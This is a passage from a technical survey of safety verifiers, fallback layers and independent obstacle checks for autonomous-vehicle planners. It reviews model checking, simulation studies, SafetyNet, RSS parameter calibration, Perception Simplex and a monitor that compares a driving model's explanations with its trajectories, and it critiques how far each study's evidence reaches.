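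Another system in the survey, by Cai and colleagues, retrieves the relevant law and uses a language model to interpret it for the planner, for instance when a school bus flashes its lights. This handles vague wording and regional differences better, but it lacks the fixed, inspectable condition that makes a verifier easier to trust than the component it checks.

### Checking a planner before release

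*Model checking* is done before release and searches every situation that a model can produce, whereas a runtime verifier examines one trajectory in one situation. König, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2024), used model checking on a behaviour planner that Bosch and Volkswagen's software company CARIAD were developing for motorways, together with the Italian research institute FBK. They examined more than 1,000 lines of code that decide when to move to a faster lane. Their tools automatically translated this code into a form the model checker could read, so developers could repeat the check after each change.

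The planner drove in a simplified world with three straight lanes and perfect sensors. Once a second, every other car could choose any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s², and it could start or abandon a lane change. One restriction kept the other cars from forcing a crash: the ego vehicle always had to be able to avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking at once at up to 8 m/s². The model checker then looked for any sequence of events in which the ego vehicle hit a car in front of it. It found two faults in intermediate versions of the planner:

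- The planner considered only the nearest car ahead in each lane. When that car began to leave the lane, a second car beyond it braked hard. The planner followed the departing car, accelerated and hit the second one.
- The planner watched only the neighbouring lanes. It moved towards the middle lane while another car entered the same lane from the far side, and the two collided.

König and colleagues reproduced both crashes in a simulator with the full driving software. They believe ordinary testing would also have found the faults, but with considerably more effort. After they repaired a small replica of the planner, the model checker proved that the replica had no such crashes in the simplified world.

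Both faults came from the data structure in which the planner stored its neighbours. The sensors could have detected the missing cars. A runtime verifier that reads the complete environment model might catch a trajectory planned without them, but one that takes its list of cars from the planner's data structure misses the same cars.

Computing time limits the method. A search for crashes within a fixed number of steps took about two minutes with four other cars and about 20 minutes with ten. A search with no limit on the number of steps, which a proof requires, took 1 to 7 hours with two cars, 16.6 hours with three and 5.7 days with four. These averages leave out runs that the team had to abort, some after weeks. Adding more than two other cars had revealed no new faults, which is reassuring for straight motorways but is weak evidence about city junctions.

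König and colleagues do not claim that a proof in their model makes the real planner safe. The model omits sensor errors, and they leave open whether its one-second steps are fine enough. They also consider the method infeasible for large neural networks at present, so a developer using a learned component still needs a runtime check on its proposals.

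## Simulation experiments with faulty and learned components

A proof covers the verdict on a single trajectory, but it doesn't show whether a vehicle whose trajectories often fail the check will get through a junction or remain stopped in front of it. In a simulator, developers can deliberately make components fail, let the vehicle crash, and replay the same scene with and without the verifier.

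Orzechowski ran his simulation experiments in CoInCar-Sim, a simulator with the same software interfaces as his institute's test car. The virtual route copies a 6 km loop through Karlsruhe with twelve junctions, a zebra crossing and several necessary lane changes. He compared two arbitration graphs built from the same components. One executed the highest-ranked applicable option without checking it, and the other used the verifier and the fallback layers.

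Both graphs used the same simple, deterministic method for driving along the road, so that planning quality would not affect the comparison. The planned trajectory followed the middle of the driving corridor for 8 s, at a speed set by a standard car-following formula. In the fail-safe trajectory, the vehicle braked as hard as possible along the same path.

### Trajectories damaged on purpose

The components made no serious mistakes under the simulator's ideal conditions, so Orzechowski added some. In randomly chosen planning cycles, the software shifted two thirds of a trajectory's points sideways by 0.5 m, half left and half right. The resulting zigzag bends more sharply than a car can steer. These errors affected only the ordinary components, not the fallback layers.

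In the stress test, each plan had a 50% chance of damage. The vehicle had to move into a turning lane, follow it for about 50 m and merge into traffic that had priority. In the endurance run, the chance was 10% and the vehicle had to complete the whole loop.

| | Without verification | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test: average speed | 9.9 km/h | 26.2 km/h |
| Stress test: time to reach the target lane | over 90 s | 34.1 s |
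| Stress test: driving corridor | left it with up to three wheels | stayed inside |
| Endurance run: distance | 5.47 km, then stuck | full route of 6.04 km |
| Endurance run: time | 1,365 s | 818 s |

Without verification, the vehicle followed the zigzags and began to swing from side to side. It drove slowly because its speed controller is designed for smooth paths and slows down for sharp bends. In the endurance run, the swinging carried it into the wrong lane near the end. It could not get back to the left-turn lane in time and stopped at the last junction.

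With verification, the vehicle mostly kept following its previous plan when a fault occurred. In this implementation, the fallback that continues the last manoeuvre is placed alongside the ordinary driving components, so that a momentary fault does not make the vehicle switch manoeuvres. At 8.6 s in the stress test, the verifier rejected a damaged lane change, and the arbitrator continued the lane change planned one cycle earlier, although lane-following was the more obvious alternative. At 26.8 s, after a longer run of damaged plans, the old trajectory had expired and lane-following had failed too, so the vehicle started its fail-safe braking. It returned to lane-following as soon as that component delivered a drivable plan.

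These runs are good evidence that the arbitration can keep the vehicle driving through frequent, short faults, but they provide little evidence about how it handles traffic. In the stress test, Orzechowski used only the checks for valid format and drivability and left out the check against other road users. The endurance run had no other traffic because the simulator cannot add vehicles during a run.

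The faults were also of a kind that the safeguards handle well. The drivability check measures curvature, and the damaged plans had excessive curvature. A plan that drifted smoothly half a metre towards the kerb would have passed both checks. Random faults also rarely last long. If faults in successive cycles are independent, the probability that one component produces five damaged plans in a row is 1 in 32 at the 50% rate and 1 in 100,000 at the 10% rate. An optimiser that fails in every tight bend would fail for as long as the bend lasts. The previous plan would then expire, and the vehicle would have to rely on its other components or brake.

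### A lane change with too little room

To test the check against other road users, Orzechowski constructed risky scenes and presents one in detail. The ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane, which is about to end, and a car with priority is approaching in the left lane. At 1.9 s, the ego vehicle is travelling at 18.5 km/h. The other car is about 5.8 m behind it, travelling at 25.6 km/h and accelerating.

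The lane-change component had two deliberately faulty conditions. Its invocation condition accepted very small gaps, and its commitment condition stayed true until the vehicle reached the new lane, whatever the other car did. Without a verifier, the arbitrator selected the lane change at 1.9 s because it served the route best. The other car did not react to the ego vehicle and had reached 33.5 km/h when the two collided side to side at 5.3 s.

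With the verifier, the arbitrator chose to follow the lane because the fail-safe trajectory of the lane change overlapped the worst-case occupancy of the other car. The verifier rejected the lane change until 3.0 s, and the invocation condition was false while the other car was passing. At 8.2 s the lane change became applicable again and passed the check, and the ego vehicle changed lanes behind the other car. The vehicles never came closer than 0.6 m, and the rejection delayed the ego vehicle by about six seconds.

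Whether the 5.8 m gap was too small depends on what the other driver would do. The other car was closing at about 2 m/s. Under the simple condition from the first lane-change example, with a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 4 m/s², it needed a gap of only 2.5 m to slow to the ego vehicle's speed. The RSS formula, with the parameters used earlier, would have required almost 20 m. An attentive human driver might well have slowed down and let the ego vehicle in. The crash therefore depended on a simulated driver who insisted on his priority. This is a legitimate worst case, but it provides little evidence of how often such a lane change ends in a collision.

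The scene also required removing two other safeguards. Orzechowski names three causes of the crash: the over-optimistic invocation condition, the commitment condition that ignored other cars, and the missing verification. Sensible thresholds in the two conditions would probably have kept the vehicle in its lane even without a verifier. The experiment therefore tests the verifier as a backup for when a developer has got those conditions wrong.

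Spieker and colleagues retell this scene in their 2024 paper. They report "significant reductions in accident risk" in the abstract, but the lane change is the only traffic conflict they describe, and they give no accident rate with or without verification. A rate cannot be estimated from one avoided collision. Even if a vehicle completes *n* independent trials without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one risky lane change in a thousand ends in a crash, they would have needed about 3,000 collision-free trials, drawn from the situations the vehicle will meet on the road.

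Orzechowski also names weaknesses of his check that the scene does not expose. One is that his software predicts worst-case occupancies only for road users who have priority, so it leaves out a driver who ignores a red light. He expects a court would partly blame the automated vehicle if it failed to react to such a driver, and suggests including at least a best-case prediction for road users without priority.

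Each component plans its intended trajectory first and then looks for a fail-safe one. In a tight situation, the intended trajectory may be so aggressive that no fail-safe trajectory exists for it, and the verifier then rejects a manoeuvre it could have accepted with a slightly gentler trajectory. Planning both trajectories together would avoid this.

To avoid needless rejections, Orzechowski also considers checking each worst case separately, with one fail-safe trajectory for a child running into the road, for example, and another for an oncoming car leaving its lane. This could also cover some rule-breaking, but it might fail if two cases coincided, as when the oncoming car swerves to avoid the child.

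### Learned planners and a test with a pass mark

Orzechowski recommends his design for learned components but did not test it with any. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds its own object detection, a rule-based verifier and a recovery planner to several existing driving models without retraining them. When all the driving model's proposals fail verification, a vision-language model, which can interpret camera images and text together, chooses from fifteen prepared manoeuvres, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle in the next lane.

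The admission rule is a score with a pass mark. A trajectory passes if

*Q* = *N* · *D* · *P* · (5*T* + 5*E* + 2*L*)/12 ≥ 0.43,

where

- *N* is 0 if the software forecasts a collision within a set horizon, and otherwise 1. The horizon is 1.5 s for vehicles and objects and 3 s for pedestrians, or longer if the ego vehicle needs more time to stop.
- *D* is 1 if the trajectory ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road.
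- *T* is 0 if the vehicle would come within about a second of hitting something, and otherwise 1.
- *P* is 0 if that something is a pedestrian, and otherwise 1.
- *E* is the progress along the route, as a share of what the vehicle would cover at 5 m/s, up to a maximum of 1.
- *L* is 1 if the trajectory ends within 1.5 m of the centre of a lane, and otherwise 0.

Further rules apply in special cases, for example when something has blocked the road for some time.

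This condition is much weaker than the ones in the earlier proofs. The forecast assumes that other vehicles hold their present steering and acceleration, so it covers one future for each vehicle instead of all lawful ones. A high progress score can also offset being too close to another car. A trajectory that comes within a second of hitting another car has *T* = 0, but with full scores for progress and lane-keeping it gets 7/12, or 0.58, and passes. It still passes at any average speed above 3.2 m/s (11 km/h). The designers added *P* to prevent this problem for pedestrians, but there is no similar term for other vehicles.

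*AutoAgent0* reports results on two benchmarks. Fail2Drive runs in the CARLA driving simulator and pairs ordinary routes with versions that contain unfamiliar situations, such as animals crossing or a wall painted to look like a road. NavSafe-∞ has 280 safety-critical scenarios in photorealistic surroundings. The success rate is the share of routes or scenarios completed successfully. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions.

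| Benchmark and driving model | Success rate alone | Success rate with AutoAgent0 | Driving score alone | Driving score with AutoAgent0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, UniAD | 32.0% | 69.0% | 45.8 | 68.8 |
| Fail2Drive, SparseDriveV2 | 63.4% | 83.4% | 66.5 | 80.0 |
| Fail2Drive, BridgeDrive | 85.0% | 90.3% | 86.8 | 88.7 |
| NavSafe-∞, LTF | 27.7% | 60.5% | 53.0 | 74.8 |
| NavSafe-∞, DiffusionDrive | 21.0% | 52.3% | 44.8 | 70.9 |
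| NavSafe-∞, SparseDriveV2 | 48.8% | 63.6% | 65.3 | 77.7 |

On Fail2Drive, most of the newly successful routes had previously ended in a collision, and collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. The gains were larger on the unfamiliar routes, where SparseDriveV2, for instance, rose from 52.7% to 81.0%. On NavSafe-∞, the rides became rougher, and SparseDriveV2's comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

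Part of the improvement probably comes from better sensing. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 use only cameras, while the added system also uses a laser scanner and a detector taken from BridgeDrive, with extra modules trained to find pedestrians and static obstacles. BridgeDrive on its own succeeds on 85.0% of the Fail2Drive routes, slightly more than SparseDriveV2 achieves with the added system. When the system supervises BridgeDrive, which already has the laser scanner, the gain is only 5.3 percentage points, which is probably closer to what checking and recovery contribute to a good planner.

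### What rejection costs

A vehicle can avoid collisions by not moving. Spieker and colleagues illustrate this with the arcade game Pac-Man. A bug disables the component that eats the nearest dots, the verifier then rejects a random move into a wall, and Pac-Man stays put as a last resort. This leaves Pac-Man in a predictable state, but he may never finish the level.

*AutoAgent0* measured the same effect in traffic by adding its parts to SparseDriveV2 one at a time on Fail2Drive. Without the recovery planner, the vehicle braked when no proposal passed.

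| Configuration | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| with verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| with verifier and better detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| with verifier, better detection and recovery | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| the same, with perfect knowledge of the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The verifier alone removed almost four fifths of the collisions, but the vehicle completed fewer routes than before. With an average of 0.095 collisions per route, at most 9.5% of routes contained one. Since 40% of routes failed, at least 30% of all routes failed without a collision, for instance because the vehicle stood still until time ran out. For a passenger this is better than a crash, but a car that stops in a live lane creates a risk for others that the collision count may miss.

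With better detection, the verifier missed fewer road users and rejected fewer trajectories because of objects that did not exist. The recovery planner raised the success rate by another 9.4 points but nearly tripled the number of collisions, since driving round an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. Even with perfect knowledge of the scene, there were still 0.110 collisions per route, so better sensors would not remove most collisions. Possible causes include the one-future forecast, the lenient pass mark and other cars driving into the ego vehicle.

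In the full system, some of the avoided collisions still ended in a stop, when none of the prepared manoeuvres passed the check. This happened most often in scenarios that require a sideways movement in a tight space. The success rate in that group rose by 18 points but remained the lowest of the four groups. In the group where the vehicle has to respond to a blockage or unusual behaviour, the success rate rose by 40 points, because there was usually room to drive round the obstacle or a reason to wait until it cleared.

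A result from the recovery planner is relevant to the suggestion by Spieker and colleagues to keep a second copy of a component in reserve. Asking the vision-language model again with unchanged input gave a success rate of 77.3%, the same as asking it once. With the same number of calls, telling the model why the verifier had rejected its previous attempt raised the rate to 83.4%. The arbitration algorithm discards this information when it moves to the next option. A verifier that returned the reason for a rejection, such as an overlap with the car on the left after 1.2 s, could help the components find an acceptable trajectory.

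*AutoAgent0* also compares its system with other safety layers around SparseDriveV2, on 160 routes driven once each. Adding an RSS check that requests braking lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, while the full system reached 83.8%. This is not a fair test of RSS, because the experiment allowed a safety layer to replace the driving model's trajectory only with one that had a higher score, and progress accounts for 5 of the 12 points. In a scene with animals on the road, RSS requested braking, but the original trajectory scored higher, so the vehicle drove on, braked later and still hit the animals. In an arbitration graph, an RSS violation would have ruled out the trajectory regardless of its other merits.

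The simulator also paused while the vision-language model was working. In the recovery planner, the model took a median of 4.2 s to answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 58 m. The paper acknowledges that its results do not demonstrate protection during such a delay on a real road, and that deployment would need a separate low-level safety control. The rule-based check is much faster, with a median of 79 ms for a batch of proposals, but this is still about four times as long as Orzechowski allows for checking and choosing combined.

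### Comparing a plan with the reasoning behind it

Some recent driving models produce a short explanation with each trajectory, such as "change lane left because the traffic ahead is slower". In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) use this explanation as a specification and test whether the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre described. This check needs no assumption about how hard other cars brake. It can reveal a fault inside the model, but a dangerous plan with a matching explanation will pass.

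One experiment used 150 pairs of explanation and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's open driving model, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Human annotators judged a third of the explanations unusable, mostly because they mentioned things that the camera images did not support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Explanations were usable in 16 of 42 cases for lane changes, compared with 61 of 75 for keeping the lane. Of the 100 usable explanations, 26 did not match their trajectory.

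Yu and colleagues tried three monitors on these 100 pairs. The simplest translates the text and the trajectory into standard labels and compares them. The second uses a language model to score how consistent the text is with the trajectory's coordinates, from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The third, which they call lane-aware, also gives the model the vehicle's position relative to its lane.

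The lane position matters because a bend in the road can look like a manoeuvre. In one pair, the model's announced manoeuvre was a slight move left to avoid a rubbish bin, and the vehicle did move left within its lane, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. But because the road curved to the right, the trajectory ended 6.6 m to the right of the vehicle's original heading and seemed to contradict the announcement.

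The table shows the results with Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model. For comparison, it also gives results for an alarm that goes off when another road user is within the space the ego vehicle could reach in two seconds.

| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms on matching pairs (of 74) | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 9) | Alarms on safe trajectories (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
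| Label comparison | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Language model with coordinates | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Language model with lane position | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Two-second distance alarm | – | – | 4 | 33 |

With three other language models, the lane-aware monitor found 21 to 23 mismatches but raised 7 to 22 false alarms on matching pairs. Including lane position improved the results with all four models.

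Most mismatched trajectories were safe, but 7 of the 26 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The best monitor, used as a verifier, would catch 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and reject about one in five safe ones. *AutoAgent0* gives an idea of how frequent rejections affect progress when there is no good alternative. It might be better to rank a mismatched plan lower, or check it more strictly against other traffic, than to reject it.

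The samples are also small, so seven out of nine is compatible with a true detection rate from roughly 40% to 97%. On a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitor flagged 7 to 10, depending on the language model, and was not clearly better than the version without lane position.

The test also excluded the explanations that the annotators had found unusable. These accompanied 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full collection, so the test omitted nearly half of the dangerous cases. Without annotators, a vehicle would need an automatic way to recognise an explanation that refers to a car that is not there. Yu and colleagues scored recorded pairs and did not let the monitor intervene, so its effect on a drive is unknown.

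### How far simulated evidence reaches

The comparisons within each experiment are convincing. In the Karlsruhe scenes, both versions of the planner had the same components and starting positions, so the verifier and its fallback layers explain the difference in results. Generalising these results to real traffic is harder, mainly because the other drivers in a simulation have to be programmed.

CoInCar-Sim itself provides only cars that follow fixed paths. To make them react, Orzechowski gave every other car the same arbitration method as the ego vehicle, with different preferred speeds and following distances. This makes the traffic more realistic, but because the other cars judge safe gaps and priority the same way as the ego vehicle, they are unlikely to violate the verifier's assumptions. His experiments therefore test whether the software handles bad plans, but provide little evidence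 of how often people violate those assumptions. He acknowledges in his introduction that simulations reproduce human behaviour inadequately.

A verifier also does well when the test measures the same things it checks, as with the damaged trajectories in Karlsruhe. *AutoAgent0* admits trajectories using a score that rewards avoiding collisions and progressing along the route, which also determine much of the benchmark result. Its verifier forecasts other vehicles with a motion model fitted to CARLA and reads the lanes from the simulator's map. On a real road, the map may be out of date and other vehicles may not move as the model predicts. A more demanding test would take its faults from real planners and have people who did not design the verifier decide what counts as a failure. Yu and colleagues come closest, since their trajectories came from an unmodified driving model and human annotators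 judged the danger separately from the explanation. However, one of the paper's authors labelled most of the pairs alone.

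## Tests on recorded traffic and on real vehicles

Recordings of real traffic can show how often human drivers go outside the limits that a verifier assumes and how often a safety condition would reject ordinary driving. Tests on a real vehicle also include real sensors and an on-board computer that has to compute each verdict in time.

### The 2020 study of online verification

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, September 2020), Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff tested fail-safe trajectories on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. Their software formed a layer around an existing planner, checking every intended trajectory for legal safety and supplying a fallback when the check failed.

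One version of the test used a planner that had no information about other road users and so could propose driving into them. The vehicle still executed only safe trajectories. This supports the main claim for such a verification layer, that safety doesn't depend on the quality of the planner it supervises.

The results came from simulations built on recordings of real traffic. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a news item from the Technical University of Munich, Althoff says the simulations showed that the layer prevents accidents, brings the vehicle to a safe stop in an emergency and does not reduce driving performance. In general, if the ego vehicle brakes where the original car drove on, a recorded driver behind it cannot respond, so plain replay provides little information about rear-end collisions.

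According to *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, the results indicate that the technique could drastically reduce the number of accidents. The test does not support a claim this strong. Critical scenes show what happens once a conflict has arisen, but an accident rate also depends on how often conflicts arise and how often someone breaks the assumed rules.

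Pek, Koschi and Althoff had already described such a framework in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. It accounts for uncertain measurements and disturbances acting on the ego vehicle, as Althoff and Dolan had done in their test drives.

In the same year, Koschi and Althoff reported that the prediction step took an average of 10 ms on a test car, which suggests that it could usually run in time. Later work has mostly changed the planner inside the layer. For example, SanDRA used a language model as the planner in 2025.

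### SafetyNet in San Francisco

A year after the Munich study, a learned planner drove a real car through downtown San Francisco under the supervision of a rule-based check. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, built it at Level 5, the self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet. The planner had learned from 300 hours of human driving. The check, which they call the fallback layer, applied three groups of tests:

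- Drivability. Acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering stay within limits found in vehicle tests, which the team usually tightened for comfort.
- Legality. The car doesn't run a stop sign or red light, violate a right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- Collision. No planned position overlaps the predicted position of another road user, and the distance, headway and time to collision stay above set minimums.

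If a trajectory failed, the layer generated alternatives that followed the lane and either held the speed, kept a distance or made an emergency stop. It ran the same tests on these and executed the one closest to the rejected trajectory. An arbitration graph would instead try the next component on its list.

Vitelli and colleagues first tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving that was not in the planner's training data. Other cars kept to their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid the ego vehicle.

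| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

A collision here means coming within 5 cm of another road user, a static obstacle or the edge of the road. Passiveness means driving more than 5 m/s slower than the human driver did and falling behind that driver's position.

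The 95% drop in collisions is large, but the planner alone was poor and collided every 11 miles. More training data reduced its collisions only slowly. With the fallback layer, safety events stayed rare even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which agrees with the result for the planner that ignored traffic.

The most common reasons for rejection included leaving the drivable surface, touching the predicted position of another road user and keeping too short a gap. The team reviewed the planner's failures by hand and found that the planner cut corners and treated a bus as if it were the size of a car. It also sometimes failed to yield to oncoming vehicles near traffic lights, and the team traced this to artificial disturbances added during training.

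The collision test checks the plan against a forecast of other road users' movements, not against everything they could lawfully do. In one of the remaining failures, the last accepted trajectory had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could no longer keep a comfortable distance. A worst-case occupancy would have included that change of speed if the change was within the assumed limits.

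In road tests, the car drove just over 150 miles with safety drivers on board. It merged, yielded to pedestrians and moved round parked cars. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, or nearly five minutes in every hour, which is probably far more than collision avoidance required. At the simulated collision rate and an assumed average of 12 mph, the planner alone would have collided about once every 55 minutes. Most of the fallback layer's time must therefore have been spent on other things, such as tight gaps, comfort limits and incorrect forecasts.

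The 150-mile road trial is too short to confirm the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a drive of this length would have 0.7 collisions on average and would pass without one about half the time. It would take about 650 miles without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. Vitelli and colleagues also do not report how often the safety drivers took over. The trial does show that the combination could handle city traffic for hours with real sensor data.

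AutoAgent0 has since put a similar layer around newer driving models, but its published tests are in simulation.

### Human driving measured against RSS

RSS allows a more direct test of whether a safety condition fits ordinary traffic, because its formula needs only the positions and speeds of two cars. Researchers can apply it to recordings of people driving and count how often the gap is too short. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which develops a planner from an extended version of RSS, cites a parameter analysis of car-following on German motorways and a calibration with data from a naturalistic driving study, in which people drive as they normally would.

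The resulting rate depends heavily on the parameters. Take a driver who follows another car at 20 m/s with a gap of 36 m, or 1.8 s. With the parameters of the first RSS example, the safe distance is 62.6 m, so the driver is in constant violation. Now let the follower respond in 0.5 s instead of 1 s and brake at 6 m/s² or harder instead of 4 m/s². The safe distance becomes

10 + 0.4 + 38.5 − 25 = 23.9 m,

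and the same driver has 12 m to spare. A recording full of such drivers would give a violation rate of 100% under one set of parameters and zero under the other.

If engineers calibrate the formula's parameters until most recorded drivers comply, a low violation rate shows only that the formula describes how people drive. Those drivers may not have kept enough distance for an emergency.

The choice of recording also affects the results. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) compares several measures of how safely one vehicle follows another. On highD, a set of drone recordings of motorway traffic, changing the parameters made little difference because most of the recorded states were safe whichever parameters were used. In a second dataset, VICE, vehicles met critical situations more often, and the parameters had a significant effect. A verifier can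 therefore seem harmless in ordinary traffic with almost any parameters, even though its behaviour in critical situations depends on them.

Rare violations are also hard to find in recordings. Suppose a car ahead brakes harder than the assumed limit once in 10,000 hours of driving. A 100-hour recording would have a 99% chance of containing no such event. A single event would disprove the assumption, but a recording without one provides very little information about how rare such events are.

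### Bertha in Karlsruhe

Orzechowski reports that an early version of the arbitration graph has selected the manoeuvres of Bertha, a test car at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), on regular drives on public roads since summer 2020. It replaced a finite state machine, and he says it has made new manoeuvres easier to develop and add.

Bertha's main route is the 6 km loop that he later copied for his simulations. It has several awkward stretches:

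- On one street, cars share their lane with trams.
- At another point, two lanes of traffic merge alternately.
- Before a large junction, the car has to cross a cycle path that runs alongside the road.

The graph on the car had the same five components as the earlier urban example. Lane-following did most of the driving. The emergency stop became active after parking and held the car at a standstill.

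These drives are evidence that the selection method works with real sensors in real traffic. They provide no evidence about the verifier, because the components on Bertha returned driving corridors. Orzechowski only later replaced these with the planned and fail-safe trajectories that the verifier needs. For safety reasons, a person also had to release the car at stop lines, so the decision to enter a junction, one of the hardest to verify, was not fully automated. He reports neither mileage nor the number of interventions, so the drives can't be compared with the older state machine.

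Adding verification to Bertha may take fairly little software work, because the team already moves code between the simulator and the car and replays faults from the road in simulation. The larger obstacle is the environment model, which in the simulator comes from ideal conditions.

### When planner and verifier miss the same object

If the planner and the verifier use the same environment model, neither can account for an object missing from it. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for object detectors, calls this a silent failure because the planner receives no sign that anything is missing. Poor weather, few sensor returns and complicated occlusion make such failures more likely.

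A missed object is dangerous only if it matters at that moment. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses this to estimate how often errors in perception lead to failures of the whole vehicle on motorways. For each range of speeds *i*, the model combines three quantities:

- *p*, the share of driving time in that range
- *m*, the rate at which perception misses a relevant vehicle
- *s*, the probability that the traffic situation makes a miss potentially dangerous

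The failure rate is the sum of *pᵢmᵢsᵢ* over all speed ranges. The highD recordings supply the first and third quantities.

If a car fails to detect the vehicle ahead once in 1,000 hours, and 10% of those failures would be dangerous, it would have one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. A verifier that uses the same environment model would not change this rate. A separate obstacle check that fails in 1% of such cases would reduce it to one in a million hours, but only if the check and the car's own detection fail independently. RSS requires the same independence between redundant sensors.

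### A detector with provable limits

A separate check needs a way of finding obstacles that does not share the weaknesses of a learned detector. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a geometric algorithm on data from a laser scanner. The scanner sends beams at different vertical angles and measures the distance to what each beam hits. On a flat road, a line between neighbouring hits is level. If its slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm treats the higher point as part of an obstacle.

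The algorithm does not have to recognise a lorry or a pedestrian, because the car must avoid both. Because the algorithm is simple, Bansal and colleagues can calculate how tall an object must be for the algorithm to be certain to detect it at a given distance. The safety layer compares the obstacles the algorithm finds with those the learned detector finds. If the learned detector has missed one that could get in the car's way before the car can stop, the safety layer brakes.

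The detection distance leads to a speed limit. With braking *b*, delay *L* and available stopping distance *D*, the highest safe speed is

*v* = √((*bL*)² + 2*bD*) − *bL*.

Bansal and colleagues use *b* = 7.5 m/s² and *L* = 0.01 s. In their simulated car, the scanner is certain to detect the 0.75 m high rear of a saloon from about 21 m away. For that distance, the formula gives 17.71 m/s (64 km/h).

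That delay is an optimistic estimate. In their measurements, detecting obstacles took up to 38 ms and deciding whether to brake took up to another 10 ms, not counting time spent waiting for data. If waiting for a scan and building up brake pressure add up to 0.3 s, the safe speed falls to 15.7 m/s (56 km/h).

Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a range of 100 m in clear air would fall to 10 m and 1 m. With the original delay and dry-road braking, the car's speed limits would be about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog. The car also has to determine the scanner's current range, a problem they leave to other work.

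The detector was tested on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of sensor recordings from Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles. About 5,200 were too close for the roof scanner, and of the rest, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. The software counted 7,402 of these as detected, leaving 163 (2.2%) as possible misses.

Bansal and colleagues inspected the 163 apparent misses by hand and found no real ones. They judged that the label was too large or out of place in 153 cases, and that the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes in the other ten. This is encouraging, but they were judging their own method. The 7,565 obstacles are also not independent trials, because the same vehicle appears in many successive frames. For example, all ten split detections were of the same vehicle.

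In 2,400 simulated runs, the ego vehicle approached another vehicle in its path at 5 to 40 m/s. In a third of the runs, the team deleted this vehicle from the output of the learned detector. Below 17.71 m/s, the results matched those of a car that braked fully from the start. Above that speed, the ego vehicle had more collisions than with immediate braking.

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, so it does not extend to a cyclist who rides into the car's path. It also assumes that the scanner works and that every solid surface returns its beam. Once the learned detector has also found the object, the safety layer releases the brake, even if a collision follows, and leaves the decision to the planner. It does so because hitting a deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot compare those outcomes.

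### Letting the two layers exchange information

A cautious obstacle check can make a car brake for things that are not in its way. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) write in *Synergistic Simplex* that the earlier design can make the car drive considerably worse even when the learned detector has no fault. Their new version lets the two layers pass information to each other.

When the safety layer rejects an action, it now reports the violated limit to the learned software and requests another action. If the second proposal passes, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the safety layer uses its own safe action. AutoAgent0's verifier gives its recovery planner similar feedback.

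The safety layer may also use some learned results, such as the position of the lane. Certification standards normally forbid this, since a wrong lane boundary could make the safety layer place a real obstacle outside the car's path. The paper sorts the learned functions by how errors can spread. A function is independent of the obstacle detector if neither uses the other's output, directly or through other functions, and lane detection meets this definition. But lane detection and the obstacle detector may read the same sensor, so this independence does not protect against dirt covering the scanner. The safety proofs also hold only within the limits of the safety layer's own detector.

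### A separate scanner with its own brake

A group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich has given its test vehicle a second laser scanner, mounted low at the front, and a small computer that can apply the brakes. The scanner covers space close to the car that the roof scanner may miss. The computer receives only the planned trajectory from the main system. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the computer determines when to brake.

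From this trajectory, the computer calculates the strip of road that the car's body will sweep within its stopping distance. In a bend, the corners of the body swing outside the path of the wheels. In a simulation, the team drove the car at up to 30 km/h towards a cylinder at the outer edge of the strip. With a simple parallelogram as the monitored area, the car detected the cylinder too late and hit it in 36.1% of trials. With the full swept area, it always stopped in time. In recordings of drives on the campus, the calculated strip stayed aligned with the car despite sensor noise and errors in its estimated position, but these recordings did not test the braking.

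The braking figures come from 400,000 simulated encounters at 3 to 30 km/h. In half of them a car ahead braked, and in the other half a target about the size of a pedestrian crossed the road.

| | Car ahead brakes | Target crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions that prompt braking could avoid | 140,292 | 34,663 |
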